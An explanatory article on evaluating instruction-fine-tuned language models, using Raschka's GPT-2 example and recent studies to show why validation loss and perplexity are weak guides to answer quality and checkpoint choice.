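# Evaluating fine-tuned instruction-following language models before deployment

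## Instruction fine-tuning and the question asked before release

Instruction fine-tuning is a stage in building chatbots and other assistants from language models. A language model first learns to predict text from a very large collection of it. Developers then train it on instructions paired with desired answers, so that it carries out requests instead of merely continuing them. Before releasing the model, they have to decide whether its answers are good enough. Training routinely produces one measurement, the loss, which shows how well the model predicts the words of answers that somebody else wrote. Developers need other evidence to judge whether the model's own answers are correct or useful.

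*Build a Large Language Model (From Scratch)* (Raschka, 2024), a teaching text by the AI researcher and educator Sebastian Raschka, takes readers through the whole procedure with a model small enough to train on a laptop. The model, OpenAI's GPT-2, dates from 2019 and is far less capable than current systems. The small scale helps explain evaluation because Raschka prints the data, the losses and some of the answers, and anyone with a good graphics card can repeat the run in about a minute.

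### From predicting text to answering

A language model processes text as tokens, which are pieces of text that a separate program called the tokenizer splits and numbers. Common words usually get one token each, while rare ones are split into several. In an example from Raschka, GPT-2's tokenizer turns the 17 bytes of "This is some text" into 4 tokens. Its vocabulary has 50,257 tokens. Given the tokens so far, the model computes the probability that each token in the vocabulary comes next. Training adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine these probabilities, to raise the probability of the token that came next in the training text. The "medium" version of GPT-2 has 355 million parameters.

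A model with only this general training is called a base model. It continues text well, but a good continuation of a question isn't always an answer. Raschka notes that if a prompt looks like the opening of a forum thread, the model may continue the thread. In an example from another Manning textbook, a base model asked "What is the boiling point of water?" might continue with related but unhelpful text, while an instruction-tuned model answers directly.

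Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) teaches a model to follow instructions by demonstration. The model still learns to predict the next token, but the text now consists of an instruction followed by the answer the developer wants. One of the 1,100 pairs in Raschka's dataset asks for the correct spelling of "Ocassion", and the stored answer is "The correct spelling is 'Occasion.'" The model learns the style of these answers as well as their content, so if most of them are short, its own tend to be short. Raschka warns that fine-tuning mainly changes how a model uses abilities it already has. It is not a dependable way to add broad knowledge, and it does not stop a model from making things up.

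Each pair goes into the training data inside a prompt template, a fixed frame of text. Raschka uses the frame of Alpaca, an instruction-following model that Stanford University released in 2023. It opens with a sentence that introduces the instruction, followed by headed sections for the instruction, any input and the response. Thomas (2025), a software engineer who worked through the book, observes in *Writing an LLM from scratch, part 25* that this frame suits a single request and reply. He suspects it was designed that way because early models could take in little text at once (1,024 tokens for GPT-2). Assistants now mostly use chat templates, in which special tokens mark the turns of user and assistant. Whichever template the developer picks, it has to be the same in testing as in training, because a sound model may give poor answers when the frame is unfamiliar.

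Before training starts, the developer divides the pairs into three groups. Raschka puts 935 into the training set, 55 into the validation set and 110 into the test set. Only the training set changes the parameters. *Fine-Tuning GPT-2 for Spam Classification* (Bowne-Anderson and Raschka, 2024) describes using the validation set to monitor training and choose settings, such as the number of epochs (passes through the training set). The developer must not use the test set for any of those choices. A developer who tries ten settings and keeps the one that does best on certain examples has partly fitted the model to those examples, so its results on them no longer fairly measure how it will do on new ones. The answer stored with each test instruction is called its reference answer.

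During training, a developer can save copies of the model, called checkpoints, and the last one is not always the best. Thomas once trained a model for five epochs instead of two because of a typing error. After the second epoch, the loss on the validation set rose fairly steadily while the loss on the training set kept falling, which is the usual sign of overfitting. The model was fitting its training examples more closely and getting worse at predicting others. Researchers may also track measures other than loss. For *"High-Quality" Data for Early-Stage Instruction Tuning* (2026), the team had the partly trained model answer 100 validation prompts at four points in every epoch, and had Claude Sonnet 5, an Anthropic model, mark each answer from 1 to 10.

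A model outputs only probabilities, one token at a time, so the developer also needs a decoding rule to get an answer from any checkpoint. Columbia University's natural language processing course, *COMS 4705*, defines greedy decoding as picking the most likely token at each step. Sampling draws a token at random in proportion to the probabilities, usually after adjusting them with a setting called temperature. Raschka gives an example with five candidate tokens whose probabilities are 0.50, 0.25, 0.15, 0.07 and 0.03. Greedy decoding always picks the first, while plain sampling picks it half the time. A temperature T raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to 1. At T = 0.5 this means squaring the probabilities, which raises the first candidate's to about 0.73. Temperatures above 1 make the less likely tokens more likely to be chosen.

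Greedy decoding gives the same answer to the same prompt on every run, apart from the effects of small numerical differences between machines. Sampling can give a different answer each time, so a user may get a worse answer than the one tested. Testing with one decoding method can therefore give misleading results if the product uses the other. Raschka's code uses greedy decoding by default.

### Why counting works for spam

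The book's preceding chapter fine-tunes GPT-2 for a narrower job, sorting text messages into spam and not spam. Raschka replaces the model's output layer, which covers 50,257 possible tokens, with one that has two outputs. The classifier can return only two labels, and every test message already has the correct label, so evaluation means counting the correct answers. Before training, the classifier labelled 48.75% of a sample of test messages correctly, about the same as random guessing. Raschka reports that after training it labelled 95.67% of the full test set correctly, or 287 of 300 messages.

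Even counting correct labels takes some care. The original collection held 4,825 ordinary messages and 747 spam messages, so a program that labelled everything "not spam" would have been about 87% accurate. Raschka cut the ordinary messages to 747 to make accuracy a meaningful measure. Checking whether a particular label is right, however, requires no deliberation.

The classifier is also trained with a loss, which is explicitly a substitute for accuracy. Accuracy changes in jumps, when the predicted label for a message changes, so it gives the training procedure no smooth slope to follow. Raschka therefore lowers the loss during training and counts correct labels to check whether this worked.

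A model that writes free text has the same kind of loss, but no obvious count to report with it. Two differently worded answers can be equally correct, as Raschka points out, and a third can read smoothly but contain a factual error. A program that requires an exact match with the reference will reject most good answers. Searching for a key phrase works better for short facts, but a search for "Jane Austen" would also accept a sentence denying that she wrote the novel. Raschka usually prefers a mechanical check where the task allows one, such as unit tests for generated code or a check that a reply in a data format like JSON has the required structure. Instructions to rewrite a sentence or explain an idea rarely allow such a check.

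### A small model, before and after

Raschka builds the instruction-following model from GPT-2 medium because the smallest version, with 124 million parameters, is too weak to give reasonable results. Before fine-tuning it, he tries the model on a validation example with the instruction to turn "The chef cooks the meal every day" into the passive. The model repeats the sentence unchanged, then starts copying the instruction until it reaches the 35-token limit.

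Two epochs of training follow. Manning's *Finetuning to Follow Instructions*, the publisher's summary of the chapter, reports that training and validation losses drop and the responses improve noticeably. The validation loss falls from 3.76 to about 0.66, where lower means better prediction. Most of the fall comes very early, with the loss at 1.10 after six updates of the parameters and 0.67 by the end of the first epoch.

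Those figures are rough. Raschka computes them on five batches of eight pairs, or 40 of the 55 pairs in the validation set. He also averages the loss over the template and the instruction as well as the answer, because he leaves excluding the instruction tokens as an exercise for the reader. Every pair opens with the same two template sentences, which a model can learn almost at once, so part of the steep early fall in loss probably comes from learning the template rather than learning to answer.

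The chef sentence gives a first hint of how loosely validation loss and answer quality can be connected. After one epoch the model writes "The meal is prepared every day by the chef." After two it writes "The meal is cooked every day by the chef." The second answer is better because the instruction was to change the construction, not the verb. A single sentence proves little, but nobody could have guessed this improvement from the change in validation loss, which went from 0.67 to 0.66 between the two epochs.

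Raschka then turns to the test set and prints the model's answers to its first three instructions beside their references.

| Instruction | Reference answer | Model's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Rewrite "The car is very fast" using a simile | The car is as fast as lightning. | The car is as fast as a bullet. |
| Name the type of cloud typically associated with thunderstorms | The type of cloud typically associated with thunderstorms is cumulonimbus. | The type of cloud associated with thunderstorms is a cumulus cloud. |
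| Name the author of *Pride and Prejudice* | Jane Austen. | The author of 'Pride and Prejudice' is Jane Austen. |

None of these three answers matches its reference word for word, so the model would score zero out of three on an exact-match test. Raschka calls the first and last answers clearly correct and the second close, because cumulus clouds can develop into cumulonimbus.

"Bullet" is easy to accept because the instruction asks for a simile, and "lightning" is only the one the dataset's writer chose. The cloud answer also puts a different noun in an otherwise suitable sentence, but here the reference answer is the only correct one, and the model missed it. A grader has to know something about clouds to see the difference. Calling the answer "close" also seems generous. That may be a fair description of how far a small model has come, but a pupil who gave that answer in a test would lose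 the mark.

The two cases differ when Raschka fine-tunes with another prompt template. The simile becomes "as fast as a cheetah", which is just as acceptable, but the cloud is again a cumulus cloud. Thomas (2025), in *Writing an LLM from scratch, part 26*, reproduced Raschka's printed sample responses exactly on his own computer.

The Jane Austen answer is correct, but whether it is good depends on how it will be used. A full sentence is natural in conversation. If another program will copy the reply into a column of authors' names, the developer needs only the name, as in the reference answer, and the extra words are a fault. The test set does not settle which form is better, because its reference answer about the cloud is a full sentence and the one about the novel is two words.

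Three answers are too few to decide a release on, and the remaining 107 need the same kind of judgement. Developers can use several kinds of evidence. The loss on held-out answers takes very little compute, and Raschka places it, with the closely related perplexity, among the measures that developers usually keep for internal use. Reading the responses, as above, shows what the errors are. A program can compute how closely each response resembles its reference, or a judge model, which is a second language model instructed to grade, can score it. Raschka goes on to use a judge model for all 110 answers. People can also rate responses, but this is more expensive and they disagree to some extent. Because a test set drawn from the training data covers only tasks like those in training, Raschka also recommends checking the base model's abilities that developers want to keep, which narrow fine-tuning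 can damage. Actual use provides further evidence, such as how often programmers accept the edits that a coding assistant proposes. Developers can gather some of it in a limited trial, but much of it becomes available only after people have begun to rely on the model.

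## What the loss measures and what it leaves out

The loss that a fine-tuning run reports is an average cost per token of the reference answers. For each token, the training program takes the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave it and reverses the sign. A token with probability 1 costs nothing, one with probability 0.5 costs 0.69, and one with probability 0.01 costs 4.6. The full name of the average is the mean negative log-likelihood:

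$$L = -\frac{1}{|R|}\sum_{t \in R} \ln p(x_t \mid x_{<t})$$

R is the set of positions that hold answer tokens, and |R| is their number. The token at position t is $x_t$, and $x_{<t}$ is everything before it, including the instruction. When the answers come from the validation set, L is the validation loss. Perplexity is the exponential of L, so it rises whenever L rises and ranks models in the same order. A perplexity of 2 means that the model's average uncertainty equals that of a choice between two equally likely tokens. The final validation loss in Raschka's GPT-2 example, about 0.66, corresponds to a perplexity of about 1.9.

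The model reads the instruction tokens, but they usually do not count towards the average. Training code masks them by replacing their labels with −100, which PyTorch skips when computing the loss. It also masks padding, the filler that makes all examples in a batch equally long. Sebastian Raschka illustrates the reason for masking instructions with a record of 1,000 prompt tokens and 50 answer tokens, where about 95% of the terms in an unmasked average would concern text that the user supplies. Hugging Face's *SFT Trainer*, the manual for a widely used training tool, lists masking as the default for prompt-and-completion data. For data stored as whole conversations, the developer has to switch on an option that restricts the loss to the assistant's turns.

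Some researchers also count the instruction in the loss. *Instruction Tuning With Loss Over Instructions* (2024) proposes including instruction tokens but not template tokens, and *On the Effect of Instruction Tuning Loss on Generalization* (2025) gives prompt and answer tokens separate weights. The loss depends on which tokens are counted and how they are weighted, so the same model can have several losses on the same data.

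The loss per token also depends on the tokenizer. If the losses on GPT-2's 4 tokens for "This is some text" add up to 8 nats, the loss is 2.0 per token. If another tokenizer split the same text into 8 tokens and the total stayed the same, the loss would be 1.0 per token. To compare models with different tokenizers, *Byte Language Models* (2026) divides the total loss by the number of bytes in the text and converts the result to bits. This text has 17 bytes, so the result is 0.68 bits per byte with either tokenizer.

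Even with the same tokenizer and masking, whether a validation loss of 0.6 is good depends on the dataset. In *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning*, O'Neill, Jayasekara and Partridge (2026) fine-tuned models of many sizes on four companies' data. The choice of dataset explained 56–87% of the variation in final loss, while batch size and learning rate explained almost none.

### Teacher forcing

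The words before each token, $x_{<t}$, come from the reference answer and not from the model, a method called teacher forcing. In Raschka's cloud example, the model left out the reference's word "typically" when it generated its own answer. When the program computes the loss, it still feeds in "The type of cloud typically" and records the probability of the next token, "associated". However badly the model predicts one token, it receives the correct one before predicting the next.

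When the model is in use, no reference answer supplies the preceding words. Each token the decoding rule picks, including any mistake, becomes part of the input for the next step. *Controllable AI* (2026) points out that text the model generates itself never enters the loss during this kind of training. This mismatch between training and use is called exposure bias.

### A lower loss with the wrong answer

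The loss can be lower for the worse of two models. For example, a reference answer might have ten tokens, of which nine are routine wording and one is the name that answers the question.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of each routine token | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| Probability of the correct name | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| Highest probability of any wrong name | 0.5 | 0.2 at most |
| Loss | 0.186 | 0.343 |
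| Name chosen by greedy decoding | wrong | correct |

Model A's loss is 0.105 on each routine token and 0.916 on the name, so its average loss is (9 × 0.105 + 0.916) / 10 = 0.186. Model B's is (9 × 0.357 + 0.223) / 10 = 0.343. Under greedy decoding, both models reproduce the routine wording, but model A gives the wrong name. Model A is still better at predicting this text, because most of the text is routine. The loss gives the name the same weight as every other token, even though the answer depends on it.

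Training tools often log a second figure, the share of tokens for which the model's top choice matches the reference. Here it would be 90% for model A and 100% for model B, which ranks them correctly. But a model that got the name right and missed one routine word would also score 90%.

Because the loss is averaged over tokens, a single mistake counts for less in a longer answer. A correct token to which the model gives a probability of 0.001 has a loss of 6.9. That adds 0.69 to the average for a ten-token answer but only 0.007 for a 1,000-token answer, even if the token is the dose in medical advice. In *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong*, Veličković, Barbero and colleagues (2026) proved an extreme version of this for a common class of language models and the task of copying a string of zeros and ones. If a model copies some string with near certainty however long the string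 grows, then at sufficient length the model wrongly copies another string that differs by one digit, with almost as good a perplexity. They also tested Gemma 3 4B, a Google model, on strings of zeros with and without a final 1. The results were noisy, but as the strings grew, the perplexities for the two kinds of string converged while the probability of copying the final 1 collapsed.

### A rising loss with better answers

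The loss can also rise during training while the answers improve. This example counts only 100 decisive tokens, one from each of 100 validation answers. At an early checkpoint, the model gets 90 right, giving the correct token a probability of 0.8 each time. It gets the other 10 wrong, giving the correct token a probability of 0.2. The loss is (90 × 0.223 + 10 × 1.609) / 100 = 0.362. At a later checkpoint, the model gets 92 right with probability 0.99, but gives the correct token a probability of only 0.001 on the remaining 8. The loss is now (92 × 0.010 + 8 × 6.908) / 100 = 0.562.

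The later checkpoint answers two more questions correctly, but its loss is 55% higher, and its eight errors account for 98% of that loss. Raising the probability of a correct token from 0.8 to 0.99 lowers the loss by only 0.21, while the loss on a confident mistake has no upper limit. With greedy decoding, the user gets a wrong answer in those eight cases whether the correct token had a probability of 0.2 or 0.001. The difference matters if the product samples, because it would still give the correct token one time in five at 0.2, but almost never at 0.001.

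Fine-tuning tends to make models more confident. *Confident in a Confidence Score* (2026) found that average log-probabilities rose with more epochs in BART and Llama 3.1. It also found that, relative to changes in answer quality, more answers became overconfident than underconfident.

Veličković and colleagues worked out the general trade-off for a yes-or-no task in which the model is always equally confident. If a is the share of correct answers and c the probability that the model gives its chosen answer, the loss is

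$$L = -a\ln c - (1-a)\ln(1-c)$$

With a = 0.9 and c = 0.8, the formula gives the early checkpoint's loss of 0.362. If confidence then rises to 0.99, accuracy has to reach 92.3% to keep the loss the same. The loss can also mislead in the opposite direction, by improving while accuracy falls. A model with 90% accuracy and a confidence of 0.6 has a loss of 0.551. If its confidence rises to 0.8, its accuracy can fall to 77% and the loss will still improve, to 0.542.

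Loss can rise for reasons other than overconfidence. *Diffusion Language Models are Super Data Learners* (2025) describes models that improved on multiple-choice tests during pretraining after their validation loss had begun to rise. This is possible because the loss depends on the absolute probability of the correct text, whereas a model answers correctly if it gives the right option a higher probability than the others.

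### One reference and many good answers

The loss compares the model's predictions only with the wording of the reference answer. Suppose a model asked to describe a fast car gives a probability of 0.3 each to "lightning", "a bullet" and "a cheetah", counting each as one token for simplicity. All three are acceptable, but the reference uses "lightning", so the loss on that token is 1.20. A model that gives "lightning" a probability of 0.9 has a loss of only 0.11, though its simile is no better. The loss is also high when the reference is "Jane Austen." and the model usually answers in full sentences. Such a model would start with "The", so it gives "Jane" a low probability as the first token, even though its own answer would be correct.

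Because text can continue in many ways, even an ideal predictor could not bring the loss to zero. In *Hacking Generative Perplexity*, Franca and Tong (2026) use the standard decomposition of expected loss into the unpredictability of the text itself plus the model's divergence from the text's true distribution. The unpredictability is the same for every model on a given test set, so it cancels out when a developer compares two models, but the developer cannot tell how much of a single loss figure comes from it.

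### Errors that build up, and answers that do not end

Loss computed with teacher forcing doesn't measure what happens after the model makes a mistake. *Why Exposure Bias Matters* (Arora, El Asri and colleagues, 2022) applies a bound from imitation learning to this problem. If a model makes an average error of ε per token when it continues correct text, its total error over T tokens of its own text lies between Tε and T²ε. The lower figure applies if mistakes stay isolated, and the upper one applies if each mistake makes all later steps worse. With ε = 0.001 and 500 tokens, the range is 0.5 to 250, which is too wide for the bound alone to be much use to a developer.

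They therefore measured how error builds up as a model generates text. The smallest GPT-2 continued 20,000 Wikipedia passages, each from a 50-token opening to at most 512 tokens, and they used a copy fine-tuned on Wikipedia text in place of the ideal predictor. Total error grew almost in proportion to the square of the length. The logarithm of perplexity had a correlation of 0.9997 with the error per token on correct text, but only 0.40 with the error in the model's own continuations.

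That GPT-2 model had no instruction training, and earlier researchers had found that language models can recover from their own mistakes. The evidence on newer models is mixed. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) studied long series of simple steps and found that errors already in a model's history led to more errors. Showing the model fewer of its past turns helped, but asking it to check its work did not fix the problem. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) summarises the finding for Qwen3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters, where the effect appeared regardless of size but vanished in "thinking" mode, in which the model reasons in writing before it answers. A validation loss cannot show whether a new model has this problem, so the developer has to let it generate text at the lengths and in the mode that the product will use.

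The loss gives little weight to stopping, because the end token that finishes an answer is only one term in the average. If the model gives that token a probability of 0.01 after a 100-token answer, the loss rises by less than 0.05, but the user may get paragraphs of unwanted text. A common mistake is to use the end token as padding too. Padding is masked, so the real end token is then left out of the loss. *Supervised In-Context Fine-Tuning for Generative Sequence Labeling* (2025) avoids this because the model would never learn when to stop. If the validation code uses the same mask, the validation loss will look normal. Hugging Face also warns that with some base models, the developer must match the end token to the chat template, or responses may not end properly.

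### Decoding settings and untested behaviour

The loss formula contains no decoding rule, so a model's validation loss is the same however the product picks its words. Arora and colleagues kept GPT-2 fixed and changed only the decoding. The build-up of mistakes during generation increased the error by 61% under greedy decoding and by 25% under sampling at temperature 1.2. About 90% of the four-token sequences in the greedy text were repeats, compared with 3% in human text.

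A developer could apply the temperature to the probabilities before computing the loss, but the best setting for prediction may not be the best for writing. Amin, Yin and Khanna (2026), in *Simple Diffusion Language Models Are More Effective Few-Step Generators Than Reported*, show this for diffusion language models, which fill in many tokens at once instead of working from left to right. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.9 worsened prediction of held-out text in all 15 comparisons. Yet five judge models all rated the text higher when the sampler combined the lower temperature with less precise random numbers, which also favour likely tokens. The result does not carry over directly to ordinary assistants, because part of the reason for it is that diffusion models can pair "New" with "Angeles" when they draw two tokens of a city's name simultaneously.

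The loss also measures performance only on the kinds of examples in the validation set. If the set contains only single requests in English, the loss does not measure how the model handles a long conversation, a request in Spanish or a question that it should decline. A low loss also does not show whether fine-tuning damaged abilities that the base model had. von Csefalvay (2025), in *The post-training instrument cluster*, a practitioner's guide, warns that a falling loss curve can mask such forgetting, and that a model can have an excellent validation loss and still produce nonsensical output. Even in a toy task, Veličković and colleagues found that the link between loss and accuracy disappeared on unfamiliar inputs. The link was strong for strings as long as those in training, but absent for strings eight times as long as the longest training string.

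### The perplexity of generated text

Some researchers try to evaluate a model's own writing by generating text with it and computing that text's perplexity under a second, fixed language model. This figure, often called generative perplexity, measures how predictable the generated text is to the second model, whereas validation perplexity measures how well the model under test predicts text written by people or other systems.

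Text can be predictable without being good. When a scoring model evaluates generated text, the unpredictability term in Franca and Tong's decomposition comes from the generator, so a model can improve its score by becoming monotonous. The best possible score goes to a generator that always prints the one sequence to which the scoring model assigns the highest probability. Franca and Tong demonstrated this weakness with an untrained program that repeatedly prints the 400 most common tokens of a web-text collection in order. Its perplexity was 19.6, compared with 17.1 for real text from the collection and 20.7 for a trained model with 1.3 billion parameters. On another collection, a cycle of 64 tokens scored 29.4, much better than the real text at 56.9.

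Repetition can also lower perplexity without making text more fluent. In *On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning*, Macocco, Rodríguez and colleagues (2026) pushed models to write about given subjects, had a judge model rate the fluency of the text, and computed its perplexity under another model. Across 48 combinations of model and method, the rank correlation between fluency ratings and perplexity was zero. One model kept repeating "If you are a carrot, then you are a carrot", which is easy to predict. A fine-tuned model described a sound as "like the whisper of a sock sliding across a drawer", the kind of original phrase that is fluent but raises perplexity.

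A much simpler measure, the number of different words divided by the total number, correlated with fluency at 0.81. It works when the main fault is repetition, but a varied vocabulary doesn't guarantee sense either. Franca and Tong's 400-token cycle had a more varied vocabulary, by their measure, than real text. Amin and colleagues found a less obvious failure in a trained model, which often repeated whole passages of sensible sentences. Its perplexity was 1.5 to 4.7 times better than that of an older model, but a judge model rated the older one higher in seven of eight comparisons and equal in the other.

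### What the loss does well

Validation loss takes very little compute to calculate. The reference answer already supplies the correct preceding tokens at every position, so a single pass through the model gives the probabilities of all the answer's tokens, whereas generating an answer normally takes one pass per token. The calculation needs no judge or rubric, and repeating it on the same model and data gives the same result apart from tiny numerical differences.

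The loss also registers small changes that accuracy misses. If the probability of a correct token rises from 0.2 to 0.4 but a wrong token is still more likely, the loss falls while accuracy stays the same. *Signal and Noise* (2025) compared the signal-to-noise ratio of the usual scores on a range of tests with that of the loss on the correct answers. This ratio is roughly the spread of scores across different models relative to the random variation in one model's score. Switching to the loss raised it from 1.2 to 7.0 on GSM8K (school mathematics problems) and from 2.0 to 41.8 on MBPP (short programming tasks). The loss is therefore a precise measure of prediction, but that precision doesn't remove any of the differences between predicting a correct answer and producing one.

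The loss is most dependable for detecting a training run that has gone wrong. In some runs by O'Neill and colleagues with a very high, constant learning rate, the loss ended between 1.7 and 5.0 above its lowest value, which is enough to reject the model without a judge. Von Csefalvay treats a recent peak in training loss of more than twice the earlier average as a sign of trouble such as corrupted data.

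The loss also shows overfitting, but answers sometimes keep improving after it starts to rise. O'Neill and colleagues found that the loss ranks quality reasonably well among runs with the same model, data and method. In their runs it rose after about two epochs, and further training did not improve judged quality, so stopping at the lowest loss would have worked well. *A Few Teacher Steps Go a Long Way* (2026) trained models to carry out tasks in several steps. The loss was lowest after the first epoch in 10 of 11 runs, but the best checkpoint always came from the third epoch or later, so stopping at the lowest loss would have been a mistake.

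## Experiments on whether loss predicts answer quality

In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), Ouyang, Wu and colleagues at OpenAI described how they built InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. Validation loss began to rise after one epoch of supervised fine-tuning, a sign of overfitting, yet people preferred the answers of models that had trained for longer. The team therefore chose among its fine-tuned models with a reward model, which is trained to predict how people will rate an answer.

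Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *LIMA*, described the same pattern in a 65-billion-parameter model, which they fine-tuned for 15 epochs on 1,000 carefully chosen examples. They tracked its perplexity on 2,000 held-out examples from the Stack Exchange question-and-answer sites and had ChatGPT grade the helpfulness of the model's answers from 1 to 6. As training went on, the perplexity got worse and the grades improved. The team didn't trust any automatic measure for choosing checkpoints, so it chose them by hand, using 50 development prompts. The chosen checkpoints came from between the fifth and tenth epochs, so more training was not always better.

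This evidence is limited because perplexity and grades both rose over the same stretch of training, and any two quantities that rise steadily will appear related. Perplexity was also measured only on forum answers, which made up 400 of the 1,000 training examples, while the grades covered a much wider range of requests. Part of the rise in perplexity may only reflect the model moving away from forum style.

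Neither team measured how much answer quality a developer would give up by relying on the loss, or whether the loss works better for decisions other than when to stop training. Several studies from 2025 and 2026 report figures on these questions.

### Choosing settings for one model and dataset

O'Neill and colleagues tested whether the loss could be used to choose the learning rate and batch size within a recipe. They fine-tuned two base models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, on data from four businesses. Each run made one pass through 5,000 examples. Some runs used full fine-tuning, which changes all the model's parameters. Others used LoRA, which leaves those parameters unchanged and trains a much smaller set of added ones. Varying the settings produced 224 fine-tuned models.

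Each model then answered 200 test examples from the task it was trained on. GPT-5.5, an OpenAI model, scored the answers using rules developed with the business concerned. For customer support, the score was the share of answers that followed instructions, and for leasing it was the share without a critical error. For documentation, the score was a grade for markup and writing, and for security it came from comparing the model's list of findings with the expected list.

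The researchers compared loss with score using Spearman's rank correlation, which is −1 if the model with the lower loss always has the higher score and 0 if the two rankings are unrelated. They put the four tasks on a common scale and calculated one correlation for each combination of base model and method. The weakest was −0.38, for full fine-tuning of Qwen3-8B, and the strongest was −0.88, for the same model with LoRA.

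If loss and score follow a joint normal distribution, a correlation of −0.38 means that the lower-loss model in a random pair has the higher score roughly 63% of the time, compared with 50% for choosing at random. At a correlation of −0.88, this rises to roughly 85%.

Those pairs include some very poor settings, which are easy to tell from good ones. The LoRA runs, for example, covered a hundredfold range of learning rates. For full fine-tuning of Qwen3-8B on the leasing data and on the support data, all eight runs had similar losses, and the correlation was close to zero. The loss can therefore help a developer discard bad settings, but it is a weak guide for choosing among good ones.

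The researchers also left out four documentation runs with many answers that never ended, because the judge could not score enough of them. The correlations therefore describe models that finish most of their answers. The researchers also measured loss and score on the same 200 examples. A developer computes the loss on one set of examples but cares about answers to new requests, so the correlation is likely to be somewhat weaker in practice.

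A more serious caveat is that the researchers built the training data to pass the same judge that later scored the models. A model drafted each training answer, an evaluator explained what was wrong with it, and the model revised it until it passed. The judge would therefore accept every reference answer, so a lower loss meant that a model was better at predicting acceptable answers. In an ordinary dataset, some reference answers are wrong or badly written, and a model can lower its loss by learning to predict those too. O'Neill and colleagues acknowledge that their judge is not independent of the training data. They work for Baseten, which runs AI models for business customers. The four customers are anonymous, so outsiders have little to check the results against.

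They also tested whether flatness, which describes how little the loss changes when the model's parameters shift slightly, might improve on the loss as a predictor. Earlier research had linked flatter models to better performance at equal loss. Across the runs in a recipe, flatness predicted the task score less well than the loss did, and in one group flatter models tended to score lower. In pairs of runs with almost identical losses, the flatter model scored higher 57–77% of the time, which is too weak a relationship to replace comparing the models' answers.

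### Choosing how long to train

O'Neill and colleagues then kept the settings fixed and trained separate models for one, two, four and eight epochs. Validation loss rose after about two epochs in every combination of model, method and task, and by eight epochs it was 40–120% above its minimum on the harder tasks.

The judged task score did not get worse as the loss rose. One passage of the paper rates the eight-epoch models as good or better, but the conclusion states that the score did not improve, so any gain was probably small or uneven. The loss curve alone would have suggested a clear decline. As the previous section described, a few very confident mistakes can raise the loss a great deal without changing which answers are right.

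Longer training did weaken general instruction following in some cases. The researchers measured this with IFEval, in which code checks whether answers keep to constraints such as a word limit. Qwen3-8B scored 0.78 before fine-tuning. With full fine-tuning on the support data, it scored 0.73 after two epochs and 0.34 after eight, though it kept its skill at the support task. IFEval scores fell with more epochs in about half of the combinations, and most steeply on tasks with many instructions.

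The rising loss and this damage appeared together, but one comparison suggests that loss is not a reliable warning of the damage. The researchers also trained Qwen3-8B on the support data for eight epochs with a constant learning rate, instead of lowering it towards the end as in their usual schedule. Validation loss was nearly the same, at 0.13 with the constant rate and 0.14 with the usual schedule, but the IFEval scores were 0.15 and 0.39 respectively. The constant-rate model also did worse on the support task.

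A comparison of two optimisers, the procedures that turn gradients into parameter changes, gave a milder example. Models trained with Muon and with the more common AdamW differed by at most 0.012 in validation loss and had almost the same task scores. But the Muon models scored higher on IFEval for all four datasets, by 0.09 on average, which a developer again could not have learned from the loss.

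Fine-tuning on one business's task also lowered the score on each of the other businesses' tasks, by 0.05 to 0.44 compared with the base model when averaged over the models and methods. This matters less for a model that will do only one job, but its owner may later want to change the instructions.

In *A Few Teacher Steps Go a Long Way*, by contrast, stopping training at the lowest loss would have produced a less accurate model. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B on demonstrations from a much larger model to answer questions by searching Wikipedia in up to five turns. They measured loss on demonstrations for 818 held-out tasks and tested each checkpoint on 3,000 other questions. The checkpoint with the lowest loss answered 2.1 to 6.7 percentage points fewer questions correctly than the best checkpoint, with a median gap of 3.9 points.

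That comparison somewhat favours the best checkpoint, because the researchers identified it with the same 3,000 questions. Comparing the first epoch, where the loss was usually lowest, with the last one avoids this problem, because the choice of checkpoints doesn't depend on their scores. The last checkpoint did better in all 12 runs for which the paper prints results, by between 1.6 and 6.6 points, and the median is again 3.9. Selecting the best checkpoint by its score therefore cannot explain the gap.

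Exposure bias is a likely explanation. After a poor search, the small model has to continue from poor results, but its loss is computed on demonstrations that follow the larger model's searches. O'Neill and colleagues scored only the final reply in each exchange, so their models had fewer chances to build on their own mistakes. The studies also differ in model size and amount of data, so the number of turns may not be the only reason.

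### Keeping one checkpoint

A training run produces a series of checkpoints, and developers usually deploy only one. Chang, Zhang and Wu (2026) compared ways to choose it in *From Checkpoint Variation to Selection Gains in Supervised Fine-Tuning*. Their main collection contained 75 runs, mostly on mathematics problems and some on common-sense questions, with base models of 1.7 to 14 billion parameters. Each run had between 10 and 31 checkpoints. The tasks have short final answers that a program can check against the correct ones, so the results do not depend on a judge model.

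The choice of checkpoint looks important, since the best checkpoint in the median run was 3.5 percentage points more accurate than the worst. But choosing the checkpoint with the lowest validation loss gave an accuracy 0.76 points below that of keeping the last one. The 95% confidence interval for the difference was −1.32 to −0.22, so chance alone is unlikely to explain it.

The researchers also tried two rules based on generated answers. The first is to keep the checkpoint that answers the most validation questions correctly. The second, which needs no reference answers, is to find the most common answer to each question among all the checkpoints and keep the checkpoint whose answers match it most often. The table compares each rule with keeping the last checkpoint, on questions that weren't used to choose the checkpoint. The maths column covers 60 of the runs with complete records. For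 the common-sense column, the researchers settled on their procedure and then trained 12 new models.

| Rule for choosing a checkpoint | Maths: points gained or lost (95% interval) | Common sense: points gained or lost (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest validation loss | −0.70 (−1.37 to −0.09) | −0.96 (−1.38 to −0.26) |
| Most correct validation answers | +0.01 (−0.33 to +0.35) | +0.09 (−0.06 to +0.22) |
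| Most agreement with other checkpoints | +0.15 (−0.08 to +0.37) | +0.12 (−0.03 to +0.28) |

Both rules based on answers beat the loss, but neither showed a clear gain over keeping the last checkpoint. All four of their intervals for that comparison include zero, though they do not rule out a small gain. Comparing the rules only with the loss would have made them look more valuable than they are.

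In mathematics, more validation data barely improved the selection of checkpoints by loss. When Chang and colleagues increased the validation set from 32 examples to about 300, choosing checkpoints by correct answers improved by 0.32 points, while choosing by loss improved by 0.05, with an interval that included zero. If the main problem were random error in the loss, a larger set should have helped more. It seems instead that the checkpoint with the lowest loss often isn't the most accurate one, and that extra data only helps identify the lowest-loss checkpoint more precisely.

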